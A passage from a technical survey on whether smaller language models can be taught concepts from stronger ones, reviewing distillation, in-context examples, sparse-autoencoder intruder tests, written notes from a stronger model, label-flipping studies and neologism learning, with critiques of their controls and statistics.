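| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Small students learned more from short solutions than from long ones, and the smallest learned more from the weaker teacher. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Some differences are tiny. One test seems to have only 30 problems, since its scores go up in steps of 3.3 points, so a single problem moves the average by about 0.7 points. The 0.8-point difference between the two teachers of the 1.5-billion-parameter student could therefore be due to one problem. The difference between short and long solutions is larger and more consistent.

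Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated these comparisons and added the students' scores from before training. Training had made most of the students worse, so the original comparison mostly showed which students it had harmed less. They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers were far better than students. When they compared a larger and a smaller teacher, training helped consistently on 11 tasks, and the capacity gap appeared in 8 of those. When they compared long and short solutions, training helped consistently on 10 tasks, and the gap appeared in 2. When one teacher was much better at the task than the other, students generally did at least as well with the better one. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, so the counts are rough, but a very strong teacher evidently doesn't always hold students back.

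In teachability tests, a drop from the student's starting score matters as much as the difference between concept and control lessons. A student might score 60% on the concept at the start, 48% after control lessons and 55% after concept lessons instead. Its concept-specific gain is 7 points, but its score is 5 points lower than at the start. A study should therefore report the starting score next to the gain.

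When a student model fails to learn, the lessons may be at fault. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) notes that training has made the strongest reasoning models good at solving problems, but not at writing solutions that small models can learn from, and that even a correct solution may be too hard to follow. Li and colleagues got better results from a student with 3 billion parameters by mixing one long solution with every four short ones. The student scored 45.9 with this mix, compared with 40.3 for long solutions alone and 43.4 for short ones alone.

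The student's prior knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. Li and colleagues found a much smaller gap in a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths than in a general model of the same size. This is another reason to look for a student that knows the subject well and lacks only the concept.

Researchers can at least check whether the student is the problem by also teaching it a comparison concept of similar difficulty that other students of its size have learned. If it learns neither, the result is weak evidence about the original concept. If it learns only the comparison concept, and a larger student does the same, the original concept is more likely to be the problem.

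## Showing a smaller language model examples in its prompt

The cheapest way to teach a language model is to put the lessons in its prompt. The student's weights stay as they are, so a researcher can try a concept on several students in an afternoon. For a unit in a sparse autoencoder, the test could go like this:

1. Collect passages that activate the unit and similar passages that don't, and keep most of them for testing.
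2. Put about five of each in the student's prompt, labelled with made-up words such as "foo" and "bar".
3. Ask the student to label passages it hasn't seen, one at a time.
4. Repeat with no examples, and with examples chosen by a random direction.

The labels need to be chosen carefully because a label like "positive" gives the student information about the concept, and even neutral-looking labels can do this. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that models associate "0" with negative passages, so they reassigned the labels for every prompt.

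A harder version asks the student to write new "foo" passages. The researcher runs these through the teacher and counts how many activate the unit:

$$\text{writing score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_t f_c(y_j, t) > \tau\Big]$$

Here $y_j$ is the student's $j$-th passage, $f_c(y_j, t)$ is the unit's activation at token $t$, and $\tau$ is a threshold that ordinary text rarely reaches. This measure needs no judge, but a student can score well by copying phrases from its examples, so the researcher should discard passages that overlap with the examples. A student can also score well just by using a particular word if the unit responds mainly to that word.

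### Ten examples of a made-up word

Hewitt and colleagues tried something close to the writing version as a baseline for their method of training a new word. In the prompt, they introduced the word "~foo" through ten questions, each with an accepted answer that showed the concept and a rejected one that didn't. They then told the model to use the word in that sense from that point on. They scored the replies by counting words or sentences, or by using a language model as judge, instead of using the teacher's activations.

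In the table, 0% is how much Gemma-3-4B normally shows the concept, and 100% is how much the training data shows it. That data came from a strong model explicitly told to show the concept.

| Concept | Gemma, trained word | Gemma, ten examples | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 13% | 140% | 83% |
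| Flattery | 103% | 30% | 109% | 107% |
| Refusal | 95% | 67% | 110% | 109% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 49% | 41% | 40% |
| Average | 100% | 46% | 96% | 86% |

The two Gemini models followed the examples well on every concept except wrong answers. Flash's higher average comes from overusing the word "like", which made up roughly one word in eight of its replies if the scale is the same for all models. Without that concept, both average about 86%. Oddly, Gemma did better than both at giving wrong answers. Perhaps the larger models' training discourages deliberate mistakes, or some of the example answers were wrong in ways that are easy to miss.

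Gemma's shortfall could come from the method, the number of examples, or both, because the trained word had 2,100 training examples and the prompt had ten. Examples in a prompt also did much worse than a trained word on a more abstract concept, replies to which a stronger model gives a higher probability. When Gemma instead received an English instruction that Gemini had written from Gemma's own descriptions of the trained word, it scored 100% on flattery and 98% on single sentences. So Gemma could produce these replies but often failed to work out from ten examples that it should.

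The baseline has no control lessons either. This probably matters little for flattery, since examples of another concept are unlikely to make a model flatter anyone. But refusals tend to be short, so ten examples of refusal might also have moved Gemma towards single-sentence answers.

### Spotting the intruder

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders run a similar test for a different purpose, which is to find out whether a unit is interpretable. They usually have a language model explain the unit and then score the explanation. In detection scoring, for example, another model reads the explanation and predicts which new passages activate the unit. A low score could mean that the unit has no clear meaning or that the explanation was bad.

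Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, left out the explanation. They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Each trial used four 32-token passages that activated a unit to a similar degree, plus an intruder that activated other units but not this one. The evaluator had to pick the intruder, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

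The authors were the human evaluators. They averaged 65% over 56 units, and 78% on passages from the top tenth of activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the units and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, which is high because the human scores were noisy, with only about 10 to 20 trials per unit. With 15 trials, the measured score for a unit whose true score is 65% has a standard error of about 12 points.

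In a smaller comparison of 40 units with three to five trials each, the two human evaluators' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. On the main set, the humans generally scored higher than the models, so the models probably weren't relying on patterns that people can't see.

This is close to a teachability test because the evaluator never gets a description of the concept. The unit's activations select the examples, and the evaluator has to work out what they share and apply it to a passage that might not fit. But there are some important differences:

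- The evaluator is a far more capable model than the teacher. Claude presumably already knew almost everything that a unit in a 135-million-parameter model could represent, so it had little to learn.
- Nobody measures what the examples add. The score is compared with guessing, and not with how well the evaluator does after seeing examples for an unrelated direction.
- The intruder is a random passage, not a near miss, so a rough idea of the concept is often enough.

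The highlighting may also reveal the intruder. Paulo and Belrose highlighted the tokens that activated the unit in the four genuine passages, but random tokens in the intruder. An evaluator could sometimes pick the intruder because its highlighted tokens look arbitrary, without knowing what the other passages have in common. Highlighting tokens in the intruder that activate some other unit would make the test fairer.

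General similarity between the passages doesn't seem to explain the results, though. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that uses only similarity. A small model with 22 million parameters turns each passage into an embedding that summarises its content. A new passage $q$ then gets the score

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(q, e_i^+) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(q, e_i^-)$$

where $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ are the embeddings of passages that do and don't activate the unit, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. This amounts to classifying new passages from examples. It worked barely better than guessing, except on the most strongly activating tenth of passages, where a genuine passage outranked a non-activating one 64 to 70% of the time. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, about the same as detection scoring with its written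 explanations (0.50). Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model paid too little attention to the particular tokens that activated the unit.

Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, while people found it 65% of the time on the same units. Llama has twice as many parameters as the Gemma model that struggled with ten examples. A researcher who used a student of this size would mistake its difficulty comparing examples for evidence that hardly any of the units could be taught.

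The method also needs a pass mark. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies intruder scoring to a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, with 24 to 54 trials for each of 141 units. It counts a unit as interpretable if it scores 50% or more, which guessing would achieve for at most about one unit in a thousand. Requiring only that a unit beat chance at the usual 5% significance level would have passed 61 units, and about seven would be expected to pass by luck alone. A teachability test that screens thousands of units would also need a strict standard to limit how many pass by luck.

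### Notes from a stronger model

A prompt can also teach through written advice instead of examples. Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026), in *Artifact Distillation*, had Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems and write reusable notes on how to solve them. Each note contains a piece of advice and a trigger, which is a description of when the advice applies. The student first reads only the triggers, chooses the notes that seem useful, and then answers a new problem with those notes in its prompt. For example, the advice in one note on matching columns in two tables is to look for columns that contain the same small set of values, such as "spam" and "ham".

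Here are the scores for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on four kinds of problem:

| Problem | Haiku alone | Haiku with notes | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words into hidden groups | 68% | 67% | 92% |
| Competition maths | 56% | 55% | 95% |
| Spatial reasoning | 59% | 71% | 82% |
| Matching table columns | 50% | 68% | 80% |

The notes closed about half the gap between the two models on the last two tasks and none of it on the first two. Ozdayi and Wadhwa attribute this to what the notes added. On the column task, Haiku alone proposed an average of 2.2 matches per problem, while the correct answers averaged 3.2. With the notes it proposed 3.2, though not all were right, and the share of the correct matches that it found rose from 47% to 70%. On the word puzzles, the most popular note was to check whether the words share a hidden partner, which Haiku already did in 87% of its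 unaided answers. In maths, the notes described techniques so specific that Haiku chose none of them 75% of the time. They conclude that a note helps if it applies to many problems and supplies a step the student is missing.

The same two conditions are worth checking for concepts. A concept has to be new to the student, and it has to matter in enough of the test cases for learning it to show up in the score.

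The wording of the notes also mattered. When Opus removed 74 of the 243 notes because it considered them redundant or unhelpful, Haiku's average gain fell from 7.1 points to 3.9. Of the notes rejected as duplicates, 38% contained a concrete example, compared with 16% of the notes that were kept. The authors suggest that a weaker model may need such examples to carry out the advice.

This experiment tests whether one model can put its know-how into words that another can use. It doesn't test anything found inside the teacher, because Opus wrote the notes without a concept vector, working from problems it had attempted and from the correct answers where it got them wrong. To test a concept, researchers could give the teacher passages that score highly on the concept's vector, have it write notes on what they share, and have it write control notes from passages chosen by a random direction.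 Ozdayi and Wadhwa had no such control, although the two tasks without any gain show that adding notes doesn't raise scores by itself.

It is also unclear how much Haiku learned. In the spatial problems, it traced the boundary of each region in 23% of its answers without notes, so it evidently knew how. With notes, it did so in 46%. Even Opus improved on these problems when given its own notes, from 82% to 90%, though its gain over all four tasks was only borderline significant. A model can't learn from its own notes what it already knew well enough to write down, so at least some of the benefit probably comes from reminding a model to do what it already can.

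### Recognising a task or learning one

The same doubt applies to examples in a prompt, and researchers have argued about it for years. Suppose a prompt contains ten film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". The model might learn from the pairs which kind of review gets which label. Or it might recognise that this is sentiment classification, which it learned during training, and ignore the pairs. Pan and colleagues call these task learning and task recognition. (*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) goes further and assigns them to different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text.)

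Pan and colleagues separated recognizing a task from learning it by changing the labels in the examples. Random labels contain no information about the pairing, so any success must come from recognition. With eight randomly labelled examples, even a version of GPT-3 with 350 million parameters beat guessing by about 10 points, and larger models did no better. With arbitrary labels such as numbers, the model can get the answer only from the pairs. In this case, scores rose with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with ordinary labels.

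Flipping the labels in the examples tests whether a model learns from them or only recognises the task. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) labelled positive reviews "negative" and vice versa, then scored the answers by the true labels, so a model that fully followed the examples would get 0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models barely changed, and none of the original GPT-3 models fell clearly below 50%. Neither did the versions of Google's PaLM trained to follow instructions, although plain PaLM fell as low as 31%. At the time, this looked like good evidence that small models only recognise tasks.

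Later results make that conclusion doubtful. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, asked whether examples can override what labels mean, and answered "decisively no". His main evidence is an "override rate" of zero across thousands of predictions. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

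In his other results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the flipped labels on about 52% of film reviews after seeing eight flipped examples. Its accuracy by the true labels had dropped by 5 to 10 points after one example and by over 40 after eight. The model was about halfway to following the examples, and nothing suggests that its accuracy had stopped falling. Wei and colleagues had used 32 examples for tasks with two labels.

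*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that models usually do significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, so the meaning of the labels strongly affects performance. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped answers from examples on contextual understanding tasks.

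Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured both influences in the same models, three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the examples call for minus that of the other label. With normal labels, the examples and the meaning pull the same way. With flipped labels, they pull in opposite directions:

$$M_{\text{normal}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{flipped}} = R - P$$

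$R$ measures the pull of the examples and is half the sum of the normal and flipped margins. $P$ measures the pull of the labels' meaning and is half their difference. In Qwen3-4B, the normal margin was 5.4 nats (a margin of 2 nats makes one label about seven times as likely as the other). $R$ was about 2.9 and $P$ about 2.5, which leaves roughly 0.3 nats when the labels are flipped. The examples therefore had a slightly stronger pull than the labels' meaning, although a margin this small can make it look as if the model can't learn from flipped examples.

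The models learn arbitrary labels in two steps. First, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, to the position of the label that follows it. Then, when the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence's and copy those labels to the output. Disabling the main heads or swapping their contents changed the answers much more than doing the same to random heads, which is evidence that these heads help cause the answers.

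This is a limited kind of learning. The model learns that "foo" goes with pleasant sentences, which it can do because it already distinguishes them from unpleasant ones. A student that learns arbitrary labels for a concept may only have attached a new name to something it already knew. Pan and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility when they wrote that task learning might itself be an advanced form of recognition.

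Rules that researchers invent provide better evidence that models can learn new rules. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) made up 48 rules about seven or eight attributes, each of which could be low, medium or high. Some rules require several attributes to all be at certain levels, some require at least one of them to be, and others set a minimum number that must be. The researchers tested four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, giving them 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. The models labelled 67 to 83% of new cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They can't have recognised these particular rules from training, though the parts of the rules were familiar.

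But when Liu and colleagues asked for the rule, the models almost never stated it correctly. They listed nearly every attribute as relevant, and their stated rules classified only 50 to 63% of the new cases correctly. The models did much better when they were given the correct rule, so applying a rule was not the main difficulty. A student can therefore pass a classification test without recovering the concept. The student's accuracy of 67 to 83% also suggests that it didn't have the exact rule, because applying that rule properly would get every case right.

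Stating a rule is also a separate skill from applying it. After further training both to state rules and to label cases, a model with 7 billion parameters stated 97% of new rules of the third type correctly and labelled 98% of cases correctly. When trained only to state rules, it got 96% of them right but labelled cases no better than by guessing. So whether a student can describe a concept doesn't reliably show whether it can use it.

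### A worked example

Suppose a unit in the teacher responds to apologies that shift the blame, such as "I'm sorry you feel that way". The test has 200 passages. Half of them shift the blame, 50 are sincere apologies, and 50 contain no apology. The student sees ten labelled examples of the concept, ten chosen by a random direction, or none. The keyword rule involves no model and simply picks every passage that contains "sorry". These invented results show how many passages each gets right:

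| Passages | No examples | Concept examples | Random-direction examples | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 that shift the blame, with "sorry" | 35 | 62 | 38 | 70 |
| 30 that shift the blame, without "sorry" | 15 | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| 50 sincere apologies, with "sorry" | 25 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| 50 with no apology | 25 | 46 | 30 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 78% | 55% | 60% |

The student scores 28 points higher with concept examples than with none. Examples chosen using a random direction raise its score by 5 points, perhaps because they show the student what the task looks like, so the concept-specific gain is 23 points. The researcher should average over many random directions and several choices of examples, since one set of ten can be unusually helpful or misleading.

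The test needs the sincere apologies to distinguish the student from the keyword rule. If the researcher replaced them with 50 more passages without an apology, and the student did equally well on those, the student would score 86% and the keyword rule 85%. Nobody could tell from those scores whether the student had learned anything except to look for "sorry".

With the sincere apologies included, the student's answers differ clearly from the rule's. Among passages that contain "sorry", the student gives the concept's label to 89% of those that shift the blame (62 out of 70) and 40% of the sincere ones. With random-direction examples, the figures are 54% and 50%. The student's accuracy on sincere apologies, 30 out of 50, is hardly better than guessing. But neither group's accuracy is enough to judge the student, because it can always do better on one group by giving the same answer every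 time.

The researcher could then ask the student, with no examples, whether each passage is an apology that shifts the blame. If the student gets 90% right, it already knew the concept, and the examples only helped it guess which concept the test was about. The researcher can't ask this about a unit that nobody can describe, so a score of 78% with examples could mean that the student learned the concept or that it recognized one it already knew.

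## Training a new word while the model stays frozen

Ten examples in a prompt often failed to teach Gemma-3-4B a concept. Neologism learning uses far more examples while keeping the model's existing weights frozen. Researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up when it reads the word. The model therefore processes any prompt without the new word exactly as before. Hewitt and colleagues proposed the method in a position paper, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then tested it on a wider range of concepts.

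Each lesson has a question that ends by asking for the concept, an accepted reply that shows it, and a rejected reply of the model's usual sort. In one lesson for a concept about islands, the question is how to get promoted, followed by "Give me a $c_1$ answer", where $c_1$ is the new word. The accepted reply compares the reader to somebody surrounded by water who can't reach the mainland of promotion. In its simplest form, training looks for the embedding $e$ that makes the accepted replies most probable:

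$$\min_e \; -\sum_{(x,\,y^+)} \log p_e(y^+ \mid x)$$

Hewitt and colleagues got better results from a loss that also uses the rejected replies. Let $r^+$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the accepted reply, and $r^-$ the same for the rejected one. The loss for one lesson is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r^+ - r^-)\big) \; - \; \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r^+\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

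where $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss responds. (The formula in the paper has a plus sign where this one needs a minus, which looks like a slip.) The first term rewards a preference for the accepted reply, and the second stops training from achieving this only by making the rejected reply less probable. Before training, both $r$ values are zero and the loss is 1.39. If $\beta$ is 0.2 and training raises the accepted reply by 5 nats and lowers the rejected one by 5, the loss falls to 0.44.

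### Seven simple concepts

For their first test, Hewitt and colleagues took 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied questions and instructions, and had a strong language model answer each of them three times while following an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible". This gave 2,100 lessons per concept. They tested Gemma on 100 other questions:

| Concept | Measure | Gemma normally | Lessons | Gemma with the new word | Gap closed |
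|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | Words | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short text | Words | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
| Flattery | Judge, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | Judge, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answers | Judge, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

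The average is 92%. It is 70% with the simpler loss, mainly because the words for "like", flattery and long text did much worse. A score above 100% means the replies went further than the lessons, which isn't necessarily better.

Long text is the only clear failure. But when the researchers replaced the word with an English instruction to be as exhaustive as possible, Gemma still wrote only about 1,060 words. The limit may therefore come from Gemma or the test's cap on reply length rather than from the embedding.

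A word should work in sentences other than the one it was trained in. Averaged over five of the concepts, words trained with a single phrase closed 101% of the gap when the test used the same phrase, but 75% across a range of phrasings and 52% when a request combined two of them. Hewitt and colleagues then trained new words on ten phrasings and six negated ones, which ask for an answer that is not of the given kind. This raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%. These words were also trained for about ten times as many steps, so the variety of phrasing may not explain all of the improvement.

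### Where the AxBench concepts came from

Hewitt and colleagues also chose five concepts at random from the text category of AxBench. They trained each word on 670 instructions and tested it on 100 more. A judge gave every reply a mark from 0 to 2 for showing the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which is zero if any of them is zero:

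| Concept | Concept not mentioned | Concept described in English | New word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands and other places | 0.40 | 1.92 | 1.89 |
| Forms of the word "write" | 0.00 | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| Payments and salaries | 0.12 | 1.72 | 1.54 |
| Streams and streaming | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Images and their data types | 0.00 | 1.81 | 1.82 |

The new word did about as well as the description on four of the five concepts. With the word for payments, the replies always showed the concept but often strayed from the question.

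These concepts do come from units inside a model. Wu and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a website that lists labels for the units of sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2. But the later steps used only the machine-written labels. Hewitt and colleagues put each label in a prompt and had Gemma-3-4B write the accepted replies itself. Nobody checked whether those replies activated the original unit. If a label was wrong, training gave the new word the label's meaning instead of what the unit represents.

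Wu and colleagues warn that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. One such label is "forms of the word 'write'", although Hewitt and colleagues present the AxBench concepts as complex. Gemma wrote the lessons, so it could already do what they were meant to teach.

The method could test a unit more directly. Researchers could sample many replies to each question, run them through the model that contains the unit, then accept the reply that activates it most and reject the one that activates it least. The lessons would then depend on the unit itself, so researchers wouldn't need a label.

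### Asking the model what the word means

None of the lessons describes the new word, but Gemma could sometimes say what it meant. When asked about the word for wrong answers, it said that such replies show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalisation. Since a model can easily make up a definition, they test these descriptions with plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the request with the model's description and measure whether the replies change in the same way as they do with the new word.

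They tried two kinds of description. For the short kind, they asked Gemma for synonyms and tested each one in the request "Give me a ... answer". For the long kind, they put twelve questions to Gemma about its behaviour, each time supplying the first few words of its answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed the answers into an instruction. These are the results, with the ordinary word whose embedding the new word started from:

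| Concept | Starting word | Some of the synonyms | Gap closed by best synonym | Gap closed by long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | accurate | detailed, extensive | 24% | 39% |
| Short text | accurate | exact, precise | 58% | 110% |
| Single sentence | accurate | statement, record | 86% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unique | 33% | 100% |
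| Refusal | single | ineffective, part | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny | 24% | 127% |
| Average | | | 39% | 83% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, but much of that may be due to Gemini. When asked what flattering replies are like, Gemma described them once as almost robotic and overly formal, and twice as clever and playful. None of these means flattery. But Gemma's answers also praised the questioner's brilliant curiosity, and Gemini's instruction begins by telling the model to compliment the user's intelligence. Gemini could have inferred this from Gemma's behaviour, not the descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the same happened with the word "like", which fills Gemma's answers.

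To test for this, researchers could give Gemini ordinary replies that the new word produced, without any self-description, and have it write an instruction from them. If that instruction worked just as well, the questionnaire would have added nothing.

Another control is to run the whole procedure without the trained word. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) does this for a model that finds objects in images. It trains soft tokens, which are embeddings that correspond to no existing word, and turns their effect into a written prompt. The prompt scored 12.5 on a measure of detection accuracy, but the same procedure without the soft tokens scored 12.2. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) trains a separate model to translate such embeddings into English. The translations kept 32% of the original performance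 on average.

The plug-in check can also pass a poor description. Gemini's instruction for wrong answers tells the model to reply with a random word or a string of characters. The judge rated the resulting replies as more wrong than the lessons, which explains the 127%. But the lessons were factually wrong or flawed answers to the question, and random characters don't answer it at all.

Many of the synonyms seem to come from the starting word. "Solitary", "lone" and "isolated" are unrelated to saying "like" a lot, but they are synonyms for "single", the word that embedding started from. Similarly, "exact" and "precise" are synonyms for "accurate". In one answer about the single-sentence word, Gemma even gave an example of an "accurate" answer, as if the user had asked for one. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports the same problem with its soft tokens, which the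 model usually interpreted as the blank space they had started from. Repeating the training from several unrelated starting words would show which synonyms come from the concept.

### The "lack" case

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word. Gemma claimed that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "lack", "no" and "absence". According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, the researchers first took this for a negative result. Then they asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", and it gave little more than the names of three ingredients, followed by "Repeat". The word "lack" also shortened Gemini's replies.

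Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that causes the same behaviour as the trained word but seems to people to be unrelated to it. According to a summary of the paper's ICLR 2026 conference version, they also tried "lack" on OpenAI's GPT-5, whose replies fell from 29 sentences to 5.5. This makes it less likely that the effect is limited to Google's models.

But the summary adds that GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic", so it may have read "lack" as a misspelling. The earlier version of the paper points out that "lack" shares no word pieces with "laconic", which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because language models can often understand misspelled words. A model could also take "a lack answer" to mean an answer that lacks something, which is a reasonable guess at what the user wants.

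The published scores provide only limited evidence of how often an arbitrary word has such an effect. Asking for "a record answer" left Gemma's replies at 42.8 sentences, almost the same as without any request, so the phrase doesn't always shorten them. But asking for an "accurate" answer cut them from 787 words to 597, even though "accurate" doesn't mean short. Testing a few hundred ordinary words in the same phrase would show whether "lack" is unusual.

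Even if "lack" is a true machine-only synonym, brevity is a concept people already have. The case is evidence that several models associate a word with a familiar idea in a way that people don't, but a concept in $M - H$ would have to be an idea new to people.

### A concept defined by a stronger model

The nearest the study comes to such an idea is an experiment in which a stronger model decides what counts as the concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together. One stood for shorter replies and another for replies with more numbers. The third, "likely", stood for replies that Gemini finds more probable than a reference reply:

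$$\frac{\log p_G(y \mid x)}{|y|} \; - \; \frac{\log p_G(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}{|y_{\text{ref}}|} \;\ge\; 0.03$$

Here $p_G$ is the probability under Gemini and $|y|$ is the length of the reply in bytes. At the threshold, one of two 500-byte replies (roughly 80 words each) is about three million times as probable as the other.

The researchers made the lessons by having Gemini edit its answers to be shorter or more numerical, and by sampling many answers to find likely ones. They checked each answer for all three properties, so an answer that was both numerical and likely also became a lesson for "Give me a numerical, likely answer". The word for "likely" took much longer to train than the others, so they gave lessons that used it without the other new words ten times the weight.

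For comparison, they put five examples of each request in the prompt instead of using trained words. The table shows the percentage of replies with each property, first with examples and then with trained words. The combined score is the harmonic mean for the requested properties.

| Request | Short | Numerical | Likely | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 92 / 74 | 54 / 33 | 52 / 72 | 92 / 74 |
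| Numerical | 12 / 5 | 98 / 97 | 20 / 10 | 98 / 97 |
| Likely | 47 / 63 | 26 / 29 | 28 / 67 | 28 / 67 |
| Short and numerical | 42 / 40 | 89 / 89 | 22 / 55 | 57 / 55 |
| Short and likely | 83 / 66 | 33 / 15 | 61 / 74 | 70 / 70 |
| Numerical and likely | 6 / 4 | 96 / 77 | 11 / 24 | 20 / 37 |
| All three | 40 / 39 | 87 / 47 | 24 / 67 | 39 / 48 |

Examples worked better than the trained word for short replies and about as well for numerical ones. For "likely" alone, the trained word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for the examples. This success is more interesting than the one with flattery, because what makes a reply probable under Gemini is hard to explain to Gemma in English.

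Much of this effect may come from brevity, though. The word for "short" produced likely replies 72% of the time, slightly more often than the word for "likely" itself, at 67%. With the lessons for "short" as the control, the concept-specific gain is 67 − 72 = −5 points. With the lessons for "numerical" as the control, it is 67 − 10 = 57 points. The percentages suggest a test of about 129 questions, so a five-point difference could easily be chance. The word for "short" is also an imperfect control. Many of the short lessons were also likely, and the three words were trained together, so it may have picked up some of the meaning of "likely". A word for "short" trained separately would be a better control.

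Hewitt and colleagues reply that the model doesn't simply shorten its answers, because only 4% of its replies were short when they asked for numerical and likely ones. This is true, but only 24% of those replies were likely. Better evidence is that adding "likely" to a request raised the share of likely replies from 72% to 74% when the request was for short replies, from 10% to 24% when it was for numerical ones, and from 55% to 67% when it was for both, while the share of short replies stayed about the same or fell. So the word means something besides brevity. In all three cases, however, the replies also became less numerical, so "likely" may partly mean "use fewer numbers".

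The word might therefore roughly mean "short, without many numbers, and perhaps something else". The "something else" would be the interesting part to teach. The paper doesn't report how Gemma describes this word, although the questionnaire might give a clue.

The position paper has a simpler example of a concept defined by a model. Hewitt and colleagues had an earlier Gemma model rate several of its own replies to each question, then trained a new word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they used the word to request an "extremely" good answer, Gemma rated the replies 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they requested the opposite, the average was 3.2. The only reply they print from that second group is a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe. They report no scores for ordinary requests or for the English word "good". The same model was also both teacher and student, so it had nothing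 to learn about its own preferences.

### Teaching or pointing

Neologism learning has an advantage as a teachability test because a single embedding leaves little room for memorising the lessons. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the embedding may have about 4,000 numbers, while the lessons contain hundreds of thousands of words. However, *Concept Tokens* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained one embedding until a frozen model could reproduce a long text from it word for word. An embedding could therefore store stock phrases from the lessons, so the test should check the replies for them.

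The more serious problem is that the model is frozen, so it can only respond to the new word with the abilities it already has. Training searches a continuous range of embeddings for one that brings out the right behaviour, much as a person might try different prompts made of existing words. A trained word may combine familiar ideas in a way that no English phrase does, and perhaps "likely" is an example. But it can't give the model a new way of processing text, so most of what the method achieves is probably elicitation rather than learning.

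This could still make a trained word useful before the lessons, for checking what the student already knows. If the word produces the concept on new questions and ten examples in a prompt don't, the student had the ability and the prompt failed to bring it out. A student that fails even with a trained word is a better candidate for teaching, although one embedding may not be enough to bring out a complicated behaviour.

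The experiments with the seven simple concepts also lack control lessons. Researchers could fix this without new training by scoring every trained word on every concept. A table of these scores was informative in the three-word experiment.

In a student project at Columbia University, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared a trained word with LoRA fine-tuning. They taught Mistral 7B Instruct to give answers of under 50 words, and answers for young children, with 1,030 lessons each. The trained word had 4,096 adjustable numbers and the LoRA about 3.4 million. On 300 new questions, they got these results:

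| Method | Short answers: average words | Answers for children: judge, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 303 | 3.0 |
| New word | 53 | 6.1 |
| LoRA | 346 (median 76) | 5.7 |
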